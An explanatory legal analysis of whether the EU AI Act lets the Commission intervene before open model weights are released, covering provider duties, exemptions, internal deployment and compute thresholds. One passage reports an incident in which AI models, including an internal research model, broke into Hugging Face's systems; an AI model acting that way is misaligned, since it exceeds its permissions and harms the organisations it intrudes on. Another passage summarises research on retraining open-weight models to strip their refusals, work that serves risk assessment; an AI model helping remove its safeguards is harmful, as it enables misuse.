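# Whether the EU AI Act lets a regulator intervene before open weights are published

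## What the AI Act asks of model developers, and why release needs no approval

The Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its provisions take effect in stages until August 2028. Most of it deals with AI systems, meaning finished applications such as a program that ranks job applicants or a chatbot with its own website. Chapter V deals with the general-purpose AI models underlying many of those applications. These models, chiefly large language models, can perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and other companies can build them into their own products. Nathalie Smuha's *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* contrasts the EU's binding rules with the ethics guidelines and recommendations that regulators elsewhere have mostly issued.

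Some developers keep a model on their own servers and sell access to it. Others publish its weights, the model's trained parameters, so that anyone can download, run and modify them. In practice, publication cannot be undone, yet the AI Act does not require developers to get approval before release. An official who wants to stop a dangerous publication has to learn that the model exists, gather evidence about it, perhaps test it, and get an order issued before the developer uploads the files.

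### Providers, models and the systemic-risk class

The duties in Chapter V fall on the provider, meaning the person or body that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name, for payment or free of charge. Placing on the market means, roughly, making the model available in the EU for the first time. Article 2, which the law firm Osborne Clarke reproduces in its *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers providers established inside or outside the EU, so a laboratory in California or Hangzhou has the same duties as one in Paris.

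In its non-binding Guidelines of July 2025 on these rules, the European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP, a measure of computation) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Developers typically use about that much computation to train a model with one billion parameters, which is small. The threshold is only indicative. A model above it can fall outside the category if it does one narrow job, such as transcribing speech, and a very versatile model below it can still qualify.

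Article 51 sets the criteria for a stricter class, general-purpose models with systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model belongs to this class if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel of independent experts. The law presumes high impact capabilities once a model's cumulative training computation exceeds 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the general-purpose figure. The *Article 55* page of artificialintelligenceact.eu, an online edition of the law, defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to the high-impact capabilities of these models and can spread at scale along the value chain. The risk must also have a significant impact on the Union market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or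 reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

Computation is a crude proxy for all that, but a developer can count and forecast it before anyone has tested the model. Better algorithms get more capability from the same number of operations, so Article 51 also obliges the Commission to amend the threshold when technical progress requires it.

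Every provider of a general-purpose model has four duties under Article 53, which the European Commission's *Article 53* page gives in its current wording. It must keep technical documentation up to date, including the results of the model's evaluation, and hand it over when the authorities request it. It must inform the companies that build on the model about its capabilities and limitations. It must have a policy for complying with copyright law, and it must publish a summary of the content it used for training. A provider of a systemic-risk model must do considerably more under Article 55:

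- evaluate the model with standardised protocols and state-of-the-art tools, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave);
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at Union level;
- track serious incidents and report them without undue delay;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against theft and misuse.

It must also notify the Commission that it has such a model or will have one.

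According to the European Commission, most of the relevant providers have signed the Code of Practice, a voluntary code from 2025 that they can use to show compliance. Signing it does not certify any particular model. The Commission assesses whether the Code is adequate, and a provider that has not signed must demonstrate another adequate means of compliance.

The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, supervises model developers. Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 53* gives the legal definition of the Office as the "Commission's function" of contributing to the implementation, monitoring and supervision of AI systems and models. The Commission makes the formal decisions and has exclusive competence over general-purpose models, so a national regulator worried about a forthcoming model has to take its concerns to the Commission.

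### What the open-source exemption covers

Developers who publish weights are still subject to the Act, though some assume otherwise, but Article 53(2) exempts some of them from some paperwork. A provider that releases a model under a free and open-source licence, and makes public the weights and the information on architecture and usage, need not draw up the technical documentation for authorities or the information package for companies that build on the model. If it is based outside the EU, it need not appoint a representative there either. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a training summary. The largest models do not qualify, because Article 53(2) ends with the sentence "This exception shall not apply to general-purpose AI models with systemic risks."

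The developer of an open-weight model above 10^25 FLOP thus has the same duties as the developer of a closed one, including evaluation and risk mitigation. Below that threshold, the exemption is narrower than the ordinary use of "open" suggests. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025), a licence does not qualify if it limits use to research or non-commercial purposes, bans redistribution, or sets a threshold on the number of users. Meta's Llama licences seem to fail the last test, because they make companies with more than 700 million monthly users ask for separate permission. A developer also loses the exemption by charging for access or essential functions, but not by offering optional paid support.

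The developer of a truly open model below the threshold still needs a copyright policy and a training summary, but neither would reveal whether the model could help someone build a weapon. The AI Office has no ready-made technical file to request. A small model with a dangerous speciality comes under the safety duties only if the Commission finds out about it and designates it.

### Three ways to control a product before sale

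EU law provides for several kinds of checks before a sale, which differ in who must act and what happens if the authority does nothing.

Medicines need authorisation before they can be sold. For most novel drugs, the company submits its trial data to the European Medicines Agency, whose scientific committee has up to 210 days to give an opinion, not counting pauses for the company's answers. The Commission then decides. The burden of proof is on the company, and the drug stays off the market if the authorities don't act.

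High-risk AI systems, such as software for recruitment or exam scoring, need a conformity assessment, the usual instrument of EU product law. The system must be checked against the legal requirements before it goes on sale, often by the provider itself. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, providers of systems in seven of the eight sensitive areas listed in Annex III of the Act follow "internal control", which involves no outside body. Providers of biometric systems, the eighth area, need a notified body (an independent organisation officially recognised as an assessor) unless they have fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications, in which case they may choose either procedure. AI inside products that other EU laws already regulate follows the procedure of those laws. A substantial modification requires a new assessment.

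Companies planning a large merger must notify the Commission and wait for clearance before completing the deal, a waiting period called the standstill. The Commission has 25 working days for a first review and 90 more for an in-depth one, both extendable. A company that goes ahead early risks a fine of up to 10 per cent of its turnover. If the Commission misses its deadline, the law treats the merger as cleared. The standstill therefore guarantees the regulator time to review the merger and object, and if the regulator does nothing, the companies suffer only a delay.

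General-purpose models fall under none of these regimes. Articles 53 and 55 do not require a provider to apply for approval or wait for a decision, and the provider keeps the technical documentation until an authority requests it. Article 43, which covers conformity assessment, applies only to high-risk AI systems. The closest equivalent for models is the evaluation that Article 55 requires of the provider. It resembles internal control, but the provider of a high-risk system must complete internal control before selling the system, and Chapter V sets no such condition for releasing a model. A provider that publishes a systemic-risk model after a careless evaluation may well be in breach of Article 55, but the Commission then has to establish the breach.

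The Act comes closest to merger control, where companies must notify the regulator and then wait. A provider must notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks at most, once its model meets the 10^25 threshold or it becomes known that it will. But no provision suspends the release while officials read the notification, so a developer could publish the day after notifying without breaching any waiting rule.

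The Commission cannot impose a licence or standstill period on models by itself, because that would need a new law from Parliament and Council. Article 43 lets it use a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, to move more kinds of high-risk system from internal control to outside assessment. Its delegated powers over models, in Articles 51 and 53, cover thresholds, benchmarks, methods of measurement and the contents of the documentation.

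### The 2026 Omnibus and its pre-market checks

In 2026, Parliament and Council gave the Commission a pre-market check on certain AI systems, which at first sight resembles the approval step that the Act lacks for model releases. The check is part of the Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, as the law firm White & Case reports in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). In the final text from the Council of the EU (2026), a new Article 75(1e) makes the AI Office responsible for conformity assessments and tests of these systems "before such AI systems are placed on the market or put into service". The tests must verify that a system complies with the Act and may go on the Union market. The Commission must entrust the work to notified bodies, at the provider's expense.

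It concerns systems, however, and only those that meet three conditions. The system must fall within the AI Office's exclusive competence, which means that it runs on a general-purpose model from the same provider or corporate group, or forms part of a very large online platform or search engine. It must also be high-risk and need a third-party assessment under Article 43. Systems built on the group's own model are excluded if they relate to products under existing EU product law, and providers in seven of the eight Annex III areas assess their own systems. That leaves mainly biometric systems, and the rules that classify those as high-risk apply only from 2 December 2027.

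The recitals confirm the division. *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), circulated by the Council of the EU, contains the version that Parliament adopted on 16 June 2026, which corresponds to the final act according to the European Parliament (2026). Recital 31 keeps the Commission's exclusive competence over models under Article 88, and recital 35 presents the pre-market assessments as a way to "enable access to the Union market" for the systems concerned. A developer that publishes only a file of weights, without an application, does not go through these assessments.

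### How the 2023 negotiations ended without a licence

The Commission's original proposal of 2021 had no chapter on general-purpose models, and by the time ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 the Council was already settling its own position. Parliament's position of 14 June 2023 would have required providers of "foundation models", its term for much the same thing, to meet requirements on risk, testing and documentation before release and to register the model in an EU database. This included open-source releases. Even this position, at the strict end of the debate, would have had providers check their own compliance. In a joint paper of November 2023, the governments of France, Germany and Italy instead proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct and argued that the law should regulate the uses of AI rather than the underlying technology. The negotiators reached an informal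 agreement on 9 December, and European Sources Online dates the formal endorsements to 13 March 2024 for Parliament and 21 May for the Council. The agreed law set binding duties for every provider, with heavier ones above a computation threshold, and a code of practice to fill in the detail. The two sides had disagreed over whether the duties should be binding, and neither had proposed a licence like the one required for medicines.

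### Why publication is hard to undo

The lack of prior approval matters less for a model that stays on its developer's servers. If the Commission finds a fault after release, the provider can change the model, add filters, close accounts or switch the service off, and any correction reaches every user at once. A fine or an order can therefore still change what users have access to.

Published weights are files, so anyone who has downloaded them can copy them, share them, run them offline and retrain them for other purposes. The developer cannot see or stop this. The developer or a hosting site can delete its download page, but that does not affect copies others already hold. In 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and someone posted them publicly within about a week. Takedown requests removed some links, but the model kept circulating. A Commission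 order to withdraw or recall a model binds the provider but has no practical effect on copies others have downloaded.

In the Omnibus, EU legislators banned AI systems that generate intimate images without consent. Recital 12 distinguishes providers "retaining effective control" over a system, for instance through a web interface, from those that do not. If users get round the safeguards, the provider should, under the recital, take corrective measures that are reasonable given how it released the system, for example as open source, so less can be asked of a provider that has given up control.

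Developers build safeguards into models before publishing them, chiefly by training them to refuse dangerous requests. Research from 2025 and 2026 gives little reason to expect those refusals to survive a deliberate attempt to remove them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large group of experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, concluded that outsiders can remove the safeguards of open-weight models more easily than those of closed ones, and that developers cannot recall the weights afterwards. Wallace, Watkins, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, describe how OpenAI prepared for such removal before it published its gpt-oss models. The researchers retrained a model to stop refusing and to do as well as possible in biology and cyberattack tasks. It still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the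 company had placed below its "High" risk level, and OpenAI went ahead with the release on the basis of the model's limited capability rather than its safeguards.

Filtering the training data has had more success. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper, Anthony and colleagues (2025) removed texts on dangerous biology before training, so their models never learned the material. These models resisted later attempts to teach it to them more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after training. But they could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, and at about seven billion parameters they were far smaller than the models in the systemic-risk class.

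The Act does little about people who retrain a model to remove its safeguards. The European Commission interprets it to mean that someone who modifies a model becomes a provider, with a provider's duties, only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. For a model at the systemic-risk threshold, that would be over 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and removing refusals takes a tiny fraction of that. The original provider is therefore the last party with both safety duties and control over the model, and it loses that control when it publishes the weights. This matters less for a weak model, which does little harm even without safeguards, but an official would want to know before publication whether a model is weak.

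### When the rules apply

The AI Act's duties for model providers took effect a year before the Commission's powers to enforce them. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113* sets the general date of application at 2 August 2026 and lists the exceptions. Chapter V, which contains the duties, has applied since 2 August 2025. Article 101, on fines for those providers, is expressly excluded from the early start, and the section of Chapter IX on supervising and investigating them is not on the early list, so both applied only from the general date. The European Commission said that during that year the AI Office would collaborate closely with providers, particularly those who had signed the Code, "to ensure that models can be placed on the EU market without delay". The Office would treat signatories who had not yet fully implemented the Code as acting in good faith.

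That period ended on 2 August 2026, when the rules became enforceable, as Euronews reported in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). The Omnibus postponed the main duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028 but did not change the dates for models. The Commission can now demand information, carry out its own evaluations, order measures and impose fines, under the procedure it set out in Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755, the Procedural Regulation.

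Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have longer to comply, until 2 August 2027. The Guidelines do not require them to retrain such a model, or to make it "unlearn" part of its data, where that is technically or economically infeasible and the provider documents why. If the public downloaded the weights before August 2025, the 2027 deadline can still lead to documentation, a copyright policy and, for systemic-risk models, a risk assessment and incident reports. But any improvement to the model will reach only users who download the new version.

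## Whether the Act applies before a model is released

The Commission can use its new powers before a model is published only if the Act already binds the developer, and the Act is unclear about this. Read literally, several provisions exclude a model from the Act until its release, but others make little sense unless some duties begin during training.

### Why a developer might owe nothing during training

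The strict reading combines four provisions:

- Article 2(1)(a) applies the Act to providers "placing on the market general-purpose AI models in the Union", in the wording of the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope*. For AI systems, the same provision also covers "putting into service", which includes a company's own use of a system. For models it has no such alternative.
- Article 3(3) makes placing a model on the market part of the definition of a provider. A laboratory that is still training a model does not yet meet it.
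- Article 3(63) leaves models used for research, development or prototyping out of the definition of a general-purpose AI model until someone places them on the market.
- Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on models before that moment. Tests in real-world conditions remain covered, but the Act defines those tests for AI systems, not for models.

The duties in Articles 53 and 55 fall on providers of general-purpose AI models. On the strict reading, a laboratory still training a model is not a provider and does not yet have a general-purpose model in the legal sense. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, takes this view in its *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, citing Articles 3(63) and 2(8).

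The recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles of an EU law, support this reading. According to recital 97, the obligations for model providers should apply once the models are on the market. Recital 25 extends the exclusion to "product-oriented" research and development, so a company doesn't lose it by intending to sell the result.

This would mean that supervision starts late for a model kept on its developer's servers, and that for an open-weight model it starts just when the developer gives up control of the files.

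### Provisions that assume earlier duties

Article 52(1) is the hardest provision to reconcile with the strict reading. It requires notification not only when a model meets the systemic-risk threshold but also once "it becomes known that it will be met". Developers usually know this long before release because, as recital 112 explains, they allocate computing resources in advance, so they can tell before training ends whether a model will pass the threshold. The recital adds that early information is especially important for models planned for open-source release, because compliance may be harder to secure after release.

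These words could still apply under the strict reading. For example, a company might release a model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and then plan more training that will take it past 10^25. It would then know that a model already on the market will meet the threshold. But this case is unusual, and recital 112 describes developers who have not finished training. EU courts also prefer interpretations that give a provision practical effect, and they generally let a specific rule prevail over a general one.

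Article 54 creates a similar difficulty. Providers from outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative before they place a model on the Union market, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). If a developer became a provider only by releasing the model, the duty would apply to no one until the deadline for meeting it had passed. "Provider" must therefore sometimes include a developer that is about to release a model. The Act uses the word in the same way for high-risk AI systems, whose providers must complete a conformity assessment before sale.

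Article 55 is less clear. Its paragraph 1(b), reproduced on the legal website activemind.legal, requires providers of systemic-risk models to assess and mitigate risks that may stem from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of the model. The legislators therefore considered development a source of risk, but this wording doesn't settle when the duty begins, because a provider could assess those risks after release. Under Recital 114, providers should evaluate their models, in particular before first placing them on the market, and take appropriate measures throughout a model's lifecycle. Recital 115 also mentions the lifecycle, in connection with cybersecurity. Recitals help courts interpret an unclear article, but the Court of Justice held in *Nilsson* (1998) that they cannot justify departing from a law's actual provisions.

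The European Commission bases its position on the word "lifecycle". In its view, a model's lifecycle begins at the start of the large pre-training run, the main run that gives a model its general abilities. Anything the developer does to the model later, before or after release, is part of the same lifecycle and does not create a new model. Providers of systemic-risk models must assess and mitigate risks continuously throughout the lifecycle, with more thorough checks at intervals and before key decisions.

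The Commission also holds that the systemic-risk duties apply as soon as a model meets the condition for being classed as a systemic-risk model. For a training run planned at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, the legal presumption that the model meets this condition would take effect a fifth of the way through, when cumulative computation passes 10^25. The Commission acted on this view in 2025, when it expected companies that were training or planning to train such models to notify it within two weeks of 2 August.

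The Guidelines don't explain why the exclusions don't apply. They quote Article 3(63) in full, including the exception for models in development, and then describe duties during development without reconciling the two. The Commission had acknowledged in an earlier question-and-answer document that some duties, including notification, relate to the development stage, according to a summary on the legal research service Lexis+. The Commission also promised a clarification in that document, but the law firm Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) found no significant explanation in the final text.

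One could argue that Article 2(8) excludes less than it seems to. In the legal commentary *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, Pistillo (2025) divides development into experimentation and planning, pre-training, and post-training (the later stages that refine a model), and finds it unclear whether the exclusion covers all three. If "research, testing or development" meant only exploratory work, such as small trial runs, the exclusion would not cover a full-scale run intended for a product. This interpretation would match the Commission's choice of starting point, but it is awkward because training a model is the most obvious example of developing one, and recital 25 expressly covers work aimed at a product.

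### Which duties begin before release

Neither reading works for all the duties. The table gives the more plausible starting point for each, assuming a model above the systemic-risk threshold.

| Duty | Likely starting point | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Notifying the Commission, Article 52(1) | Before or during training | The duty covers a threshold that the model has yet to meet |
| Appointing an EU representative, Article 54 | Before release | The article sets this deadline itself |
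| Technical documentation, information for other companies and training summary, Article 53(1)(a), (b) and (d) | Release | Even the Guidelines tie these duties to models on the market |
| Copyright policy, Article 53(1)(c) | Release, but the policy must cover earlier data collection | The Commission wants providers to apply it throughout the lifecycle |
| Evaluating the model, Article 55(1)(a) | Release, with the work done beforehand | Recital 114 calls for evaluation before release; the article gives no date |
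| Assessing and mitigating systemic risks, Article 55(1)(b) | Unsettled | The article mentions development, but as a source of risk |
| Reporting incidents and protecting the model, Article 55(1)(c) and (d) | Unsettled, with the strict reading slightly stronger | Only the recitals and Guidelines extend them to the whole lifecycle |

On either reading, a developer that publishes a systemic-risk model without evaluating it is in breach from the moment of publication. The readings differ on the weeks before that. Under the lifecycle reading, the Commission could act during those weeks if it found that the developer was failing to assess its model's risks. Under the strict reading, the Commission would have been notified of the model, but the developer would not yet owe it any evidence of safety. If the developer refused to hand over test results, it could argue that Article 55 did not bind it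 until publication.

The purpose of the law favours the lifecycle reading, particularly for open weights. A duty to mitigate risks achieves little if it starts once the developer can no longer change the copies in circulation. The developer's best argument against a fine is that EU courts require a clear legal basis for one, and that under the plain wording of Articles 2(8) and 3(63) the Act didn't yet apply. A court might well accept that duties under Article 52 apply before release but reject a fine under Article 55 for conduct in that period.

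Only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, as the European Commission accepts, so the courts can reject the lifecycle reading. The Commission will still base its enforcement on its Guidelines. EU courts have held, notably in *Dansk Rørindustri* (2005), that the Commission may not depart from its own published enforcement rules without good reason. Companies can therefore generally rely on the parts of the Guidelines that favour them and challenge the parts that don't, including the lifecycle reading.

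### When a model is on the market

The argument about development matters only until the provider places the model on the market, which can happen well before the weights are public. Article 3(9) defines placing on the market as the first making available of a model on the Union market. Article 3(10) defines making available as supplying the model for distribution or use on that market in the course of a commercial activity, whether for payment or free of charge.

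Payment is therefore irrelevant, but the setting must be commercial. The Commission's *Blue Guide*, a handbook on EU product rules, describes commercial activity as supplying goods in a business-related context. A non-profit organisation can qualify, depending on how regularly it supplies products, what they are and what it intends. A technology company that publishes weights for free to attract developers almost certainly meets the test, but a university group that posts a model alongside a scientific paper may not. *The Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, a study from the Institute for Information Law in Amsterdam, identifies non-commercial models as a possible loophole in the Act's scope. Academic groups rarely have the computing resources for a systemic-risk model, but a publicly funded consortium might.

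The European Commission lists the first upload of a model to a public catalogue, hub or repository, for direct download on the Union market, as an example of placing on the market. The developer is the provider, even when another company hosts the files. The upload counts even if no one has downloaded the files, because the definition depends on supply. If the model has not appeared anywhere before the upload, the provider's duties could not have arisen earlier under the strict reading.

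An application programming interface (API) lets customers send requests to a model on the developer's servers. The Commission also counts the first opening of an API on the Union market as placing on the market. A developer that sells API access in the EU in March and publishes the weights in June has therefore been a provider since March. The developer cannot rely on Articles 2(8) and 3(63) during those three months, and it can still change or withdraw the model. This gives officials their best legal position before open weights appear.

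The advantage exists only if the API and the published files contain the same model. Under the lifecycle approach, further training by the same developer does not produce a new model, so an updated version should count as the same one. Distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one, is harder to classify. The Guidelines mention it among the techniques that make it difficult to tell where one model ends and another begins, and they do not count the larger model's training computation toward the smaller one's total. A company could sell access to a large model, publish a distilled one, and claim that the published model was new and below the threshold.

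**A preview for selected partners.** Under the Guidelines, a model is on the market once a developer first copies it onto a customer's own infrastructure on the Union market, or first makes it available there to a company that builds on it. The Act sets no minimum number of customers, so one European customer using the model in its business should be enough. But the Commission wants officials to read its examples together with the *Blue Guide*, under which handing over pre-production units for testing or validation does not place them on the market. This exception probably covers giving the model to a partner that only looks for faults and reports them to the developer.

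Many previews combine testing with use, as when a company gives partners early access for feedback and lets them use the output. Whether the Act applies would then depend partly on the contract, any payment and the actual use. A preview restricted to partners in the United States doesn't reach the EU market unless one of them builds the model into a system that it offers in the EU.

### Models used only inside the company

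Developers often use a model themselves before selling access to it or publishing it. In the 2026 version of the commentary, Pistillo cites OpenAI's statement that GPT-4 was available internally for six months before release. The commentary also cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, that companies' internal models are on average about two months ahead of public ones. If internal use counts as placing on the market, officials would have that extra time to act before release.

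In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, an article on the legal site Lawfare, Andrš (2026) warns companies that models they never release may still fall under the Act. Andrš was responding to a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the largest host of open weights. In its technical report, OpenAI attributed the broadest confirmed role to a research model that it used only internally. Andrš considers the question of whether the Act covers unreleased models especially important where companies use AI to develop its successors.

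The Act partly supports applying its duties before a model is released. According to recital 97, the duties do not apply to a company's own model if the company uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties, and if this does not affect people's rights. The European Commission infers the converse, and treats internal use as placing on the market if it is essential for a product or service or affects the rights of people in the Union. A model that runs part of a service for customers clearly meets this test. Whether a model that helps engineers write code for the next product also meets it is debatable, because the engineers could do the work without it. A company that relied on the model for most of its code would find that hard to argue.

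Pistillo sets out two further ways the Act might apply before release. The first is to interpret "making available" broadly enough to include supply to the provider's own staff for business purposes. Pistillo concedes that this strains the ordinary meaning and removes most of the difference between placing on the market and putting into service. The second, which Pistillo finds more persuasive, is that companies rarely use a bare model. They build it into a system with tools, permissions and access to data, then put that system into service for themselves. Under Recital 97, a provider's own model counts as on the market when the provider integrates it into its own system and makes that system available or puts it into service.

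This argument relies on a recital to fill a gap in Article 2(1)(a), which mentions putting into service only for systems. The *Blue Guide* also assumes that a manufacturer does not place a product on the market by making it for its own use, unless the relevant law says otherwise. In the argument's favour, recital 97 adds that systemic-risk models should always be subject to the relevant obligations because of their potential for serious harm. The argument is also limited by geography, because putting into service means use in the Union. A laboratory with an office in Paris or Dublin might be covered once staff there have access, but a developer whose staff all work in California or Hangzhou has a strong case that it is not.

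Article 2(6) separately excludes models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. Pistillo reads this narrowly, drawing on the EU's chemicals regulation, which distinguishes scientific from product-oriented research by scale and purpose. A small model trained to study how deception arises in AI would fit the exclusion, but a model that makes its developer's chips run more efficiently would not. Scale is an uncertain guide, since physics experiments at CERN are scientific but enormous. Findings from pure research can also end up in the next commercial model.

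Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), which summarises an earlier version of Pistillo's work, puts the end of the development exclusion at first deployment, internal or external. This rule would be the most useful to an official, because a company usually starts using a model before it publishes the weights. But the Commission's example doesn't go that far, and a developer that used its model only for internal research could dispute both the facts and the law.

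### Licences that exclude EU users

Some developers publish weights under licences that deny rights to Europeans, although people in the EU can still download the files. Meta's terms for Llama 4 grant no rights to individuals domiciled in the EU or to companies with their principal place of business there, but they allow end users in Europe to use products built on the models. Tencent has published several Hunyuan models under licences that do not apply in the EU.

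The European Commission addresses this only for models built into products. If a developer supplies a model outside the EU and another company builds it into a system for the EU market, the Commission considers the model to be on that market. The original developer is the model's provider unless it has clearly and unequivocally excluded distribution and use in the EU, including integration into systems intended for the EU. If it has, the company that builds the system becomes the model's provider. Tencent's complete exclusion is more likely to pass this test than Meta's terms, which show that Meta expects products containing the model to reach European users.

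It is unsettled whether making a model available for download in the EU counts as supplying it on the Union market. The Guidelines refer to uploads "for direct download on the Union market", but do not specify whether a licence that excludes EU users can keep a model in a global repository off that market. Under EU rules on online product sales, an offer is treated as made in the Union if the seller directs its activities there, and a website that Europeans can open is not enough. By analogy, a developer with such a licence and no European customers could argue that it never entered the market. The Commission could point to European downloads that the developer knew about and did nothing to block, or to promotion aimed at European programmers.

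If the developer wins that argument, it has no duty to notify the Commission or assess the model's risks, however large the model is. The exclusion moves the duties to a European company that uses the model in a product. That company did not train the model, may not know how much computation went into it, and cannot recall it. A private user who runs the downloaded model at home is not a provider. Someone who copies the file to another site isn't one either, because a provider must have developed the model or had it developed, and the Act's rules for distributors apply to systems, not models. The licence can therefore reduce the developer's legal exposure without keeping the weights out of Europe.

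### Who is responsible for a modified model

Other people usually modify open weights soon after release, and the Act does not specify when someone who does so becomes a provider. The European Commission's test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicator of such a change is that the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. For a model trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP, that means more than 2 × 10^25 FLOP. If the modifier doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the Commission instead uses a third of the relevant legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a systemic-risk model and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for any other.

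The Commission made the limit relative because training a larger model on the same amount of extra data takes more computation. A fixed limit would have caught ordinary adjustments to large models and missed extensive changes to small ones. The Commission expects few modifiers to reach the limit at present.

A modifier who reaches the threshold has duties limited to the modification, such as documenting the new training data. However, if the original was a systemic-risk model, the Commission presumes that the modified model also has high-impact capabilities, and the modifier takes on the full systemic-risk duties, including notification. The rule applies only to outsiders, so a model changed by its original developer, or by someone working for that developer, remains the same model. When a customer adjusts a model through the developer's API, control over the weights helps determine who made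 the modification. Someone who modifies downloaded weights has that control.

The one-third rule can leave no one responsible for a model's systemic risk. Suppose a developer publishes a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the systemic-risk threshold, and another company trains it further with 2 × 10^24. The Guidelines require the earlier computation to be counted, so the total is 1.1 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. But the second company used only 22 per cent of the original amount, so it does not become a provider, and the original developer's model never crossed the threshold. Several companies could also build on each other's work, each staying below a third. The Commission can respond that the one-third figure is only indicative and that a significant change in capabilities makes the modifier a provider anyway, but it would have to discover the change first.

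The Commission justifies new duties above the one-third limit on the ground that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such extensive changes will affect systemic risk. This seems to imply that the provider should foresee the effects of smaller changes, including those that remove a model's refusals. Article 55 already requires an assessment of risks from the model's use, so the developer of an open-weight systemic-risk model should assess, before releasing the weights, what the model could do after a small amount of retraining.

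## Learning that a model is coming

An official who wants to act before a large model is published depends on the provider to notify the Commission, as Article 52 requires. The Act does not require the cloud company that rents out the chips, or the owner of the data centre, to report a large training run.

### When the duty to notify begins

The two-week limit runs from the day a model meets the condition in Article 51(1)(a), or the day it becomes known that the model will meet it. The current wording, on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, also requires the notice "without delay", so a provider with its figures ready on the first day should not wait the full two weeks.

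That condition is high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has them. Read literally, Article 52 would also require a notice from a developer whose model reached the same capabilities with 5 × 10^24 FLOP.

The Commission reads the duty more narrowly. Until a delegated act adds others, its Guidelines recognise only two triggers, which are reaching the 10^25 FLOP threshold and modifying someone else's high-impact model beyond the one-third limit. In its answers to common questions, the Commission adds that it does not expect notices for models below 10^25 FLOP unless it has designated them. This gives developers a number they can check, but a developer below the threshold can get alarming test results without having to notify the Commission.

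The two-week notification period can begin before training. The Commission's test is whether the provider can reasonably foresee that the model is reasonably likely to reach the threshold. The Commission expects developers to estimate the total computation before they start the large pre-training run, and to notify within two weeks if the estimate reaches 10^25. A developer with a lower estimate must keep monitoring its actual and expected computation throughout the model's life, and notify if the total will pass the threshold.

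It is less clear when a total "becomes known" inside a company. Engineers may propose a run months before managers approve the budget, and the company may still change its plans after it has reserved the chips. The Guidelines require an estimate before the run but set no date for it, so a developer could make its formal estimate just before training starts and count the two weeks from then.

### Counting the computation

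For the 10^25 threshold, a developer has to count all the computation that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. The European Commission gives examples of what belongs in the total and what a developer may leave out:

| Activity | Counts towards 10^25? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating synthetic training data that stays private, including samples the developer discards | Yes |
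| Training other models whose weights the developer merges into this one | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Evaluations and red-teaming | No |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments | No |
| Training a larger model that this one learns to imitate | No |
| Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers during training | No |

These exclusions can decide whether a developer must notify. Suppose a developer spends 8 × 10^24 FLOP on pre-training and 3 × 10^24 on generating synthetic data. If it keeps the data private, the total is 1.1 × 10^25 and it must notify. If it publishes the data, the total seems to drop to 8 × 10^24, which is below the threshold. The Commission excludes public synthetic data because it may be indistinguishable from other public data. This suggests that the Commission was thinking of data made by others, but the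 wording covers a developer's own data too. Distillation can also keep a model below the threshold, though the developer must still count the computation used to produce any private outputs that the smaller model learns from.

Developers may choose their own method of estimation, and the Guidelines describe two. The hardware-based method multiplies four quantities:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the duration of use in seconds, H the theoretical peak performance of each chip in FLOP per second, and U the average share of that peak that the chips achieve. If the number of chips changes during training, the developer calculates each period separately and adds the results.

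The architecture-based method counts the operations the model itself needs. For some language models, the formula is C ≈ 6 × P × D, where C is the number of operations, P the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (pieces of text) used in training. The six is the sum of roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four to calculate how the parameters should change. A model with 400 billion parameters and 21 trillion training tokens would need about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The formula suits "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, so applying the formula to their full parameter count would give too high a figure.

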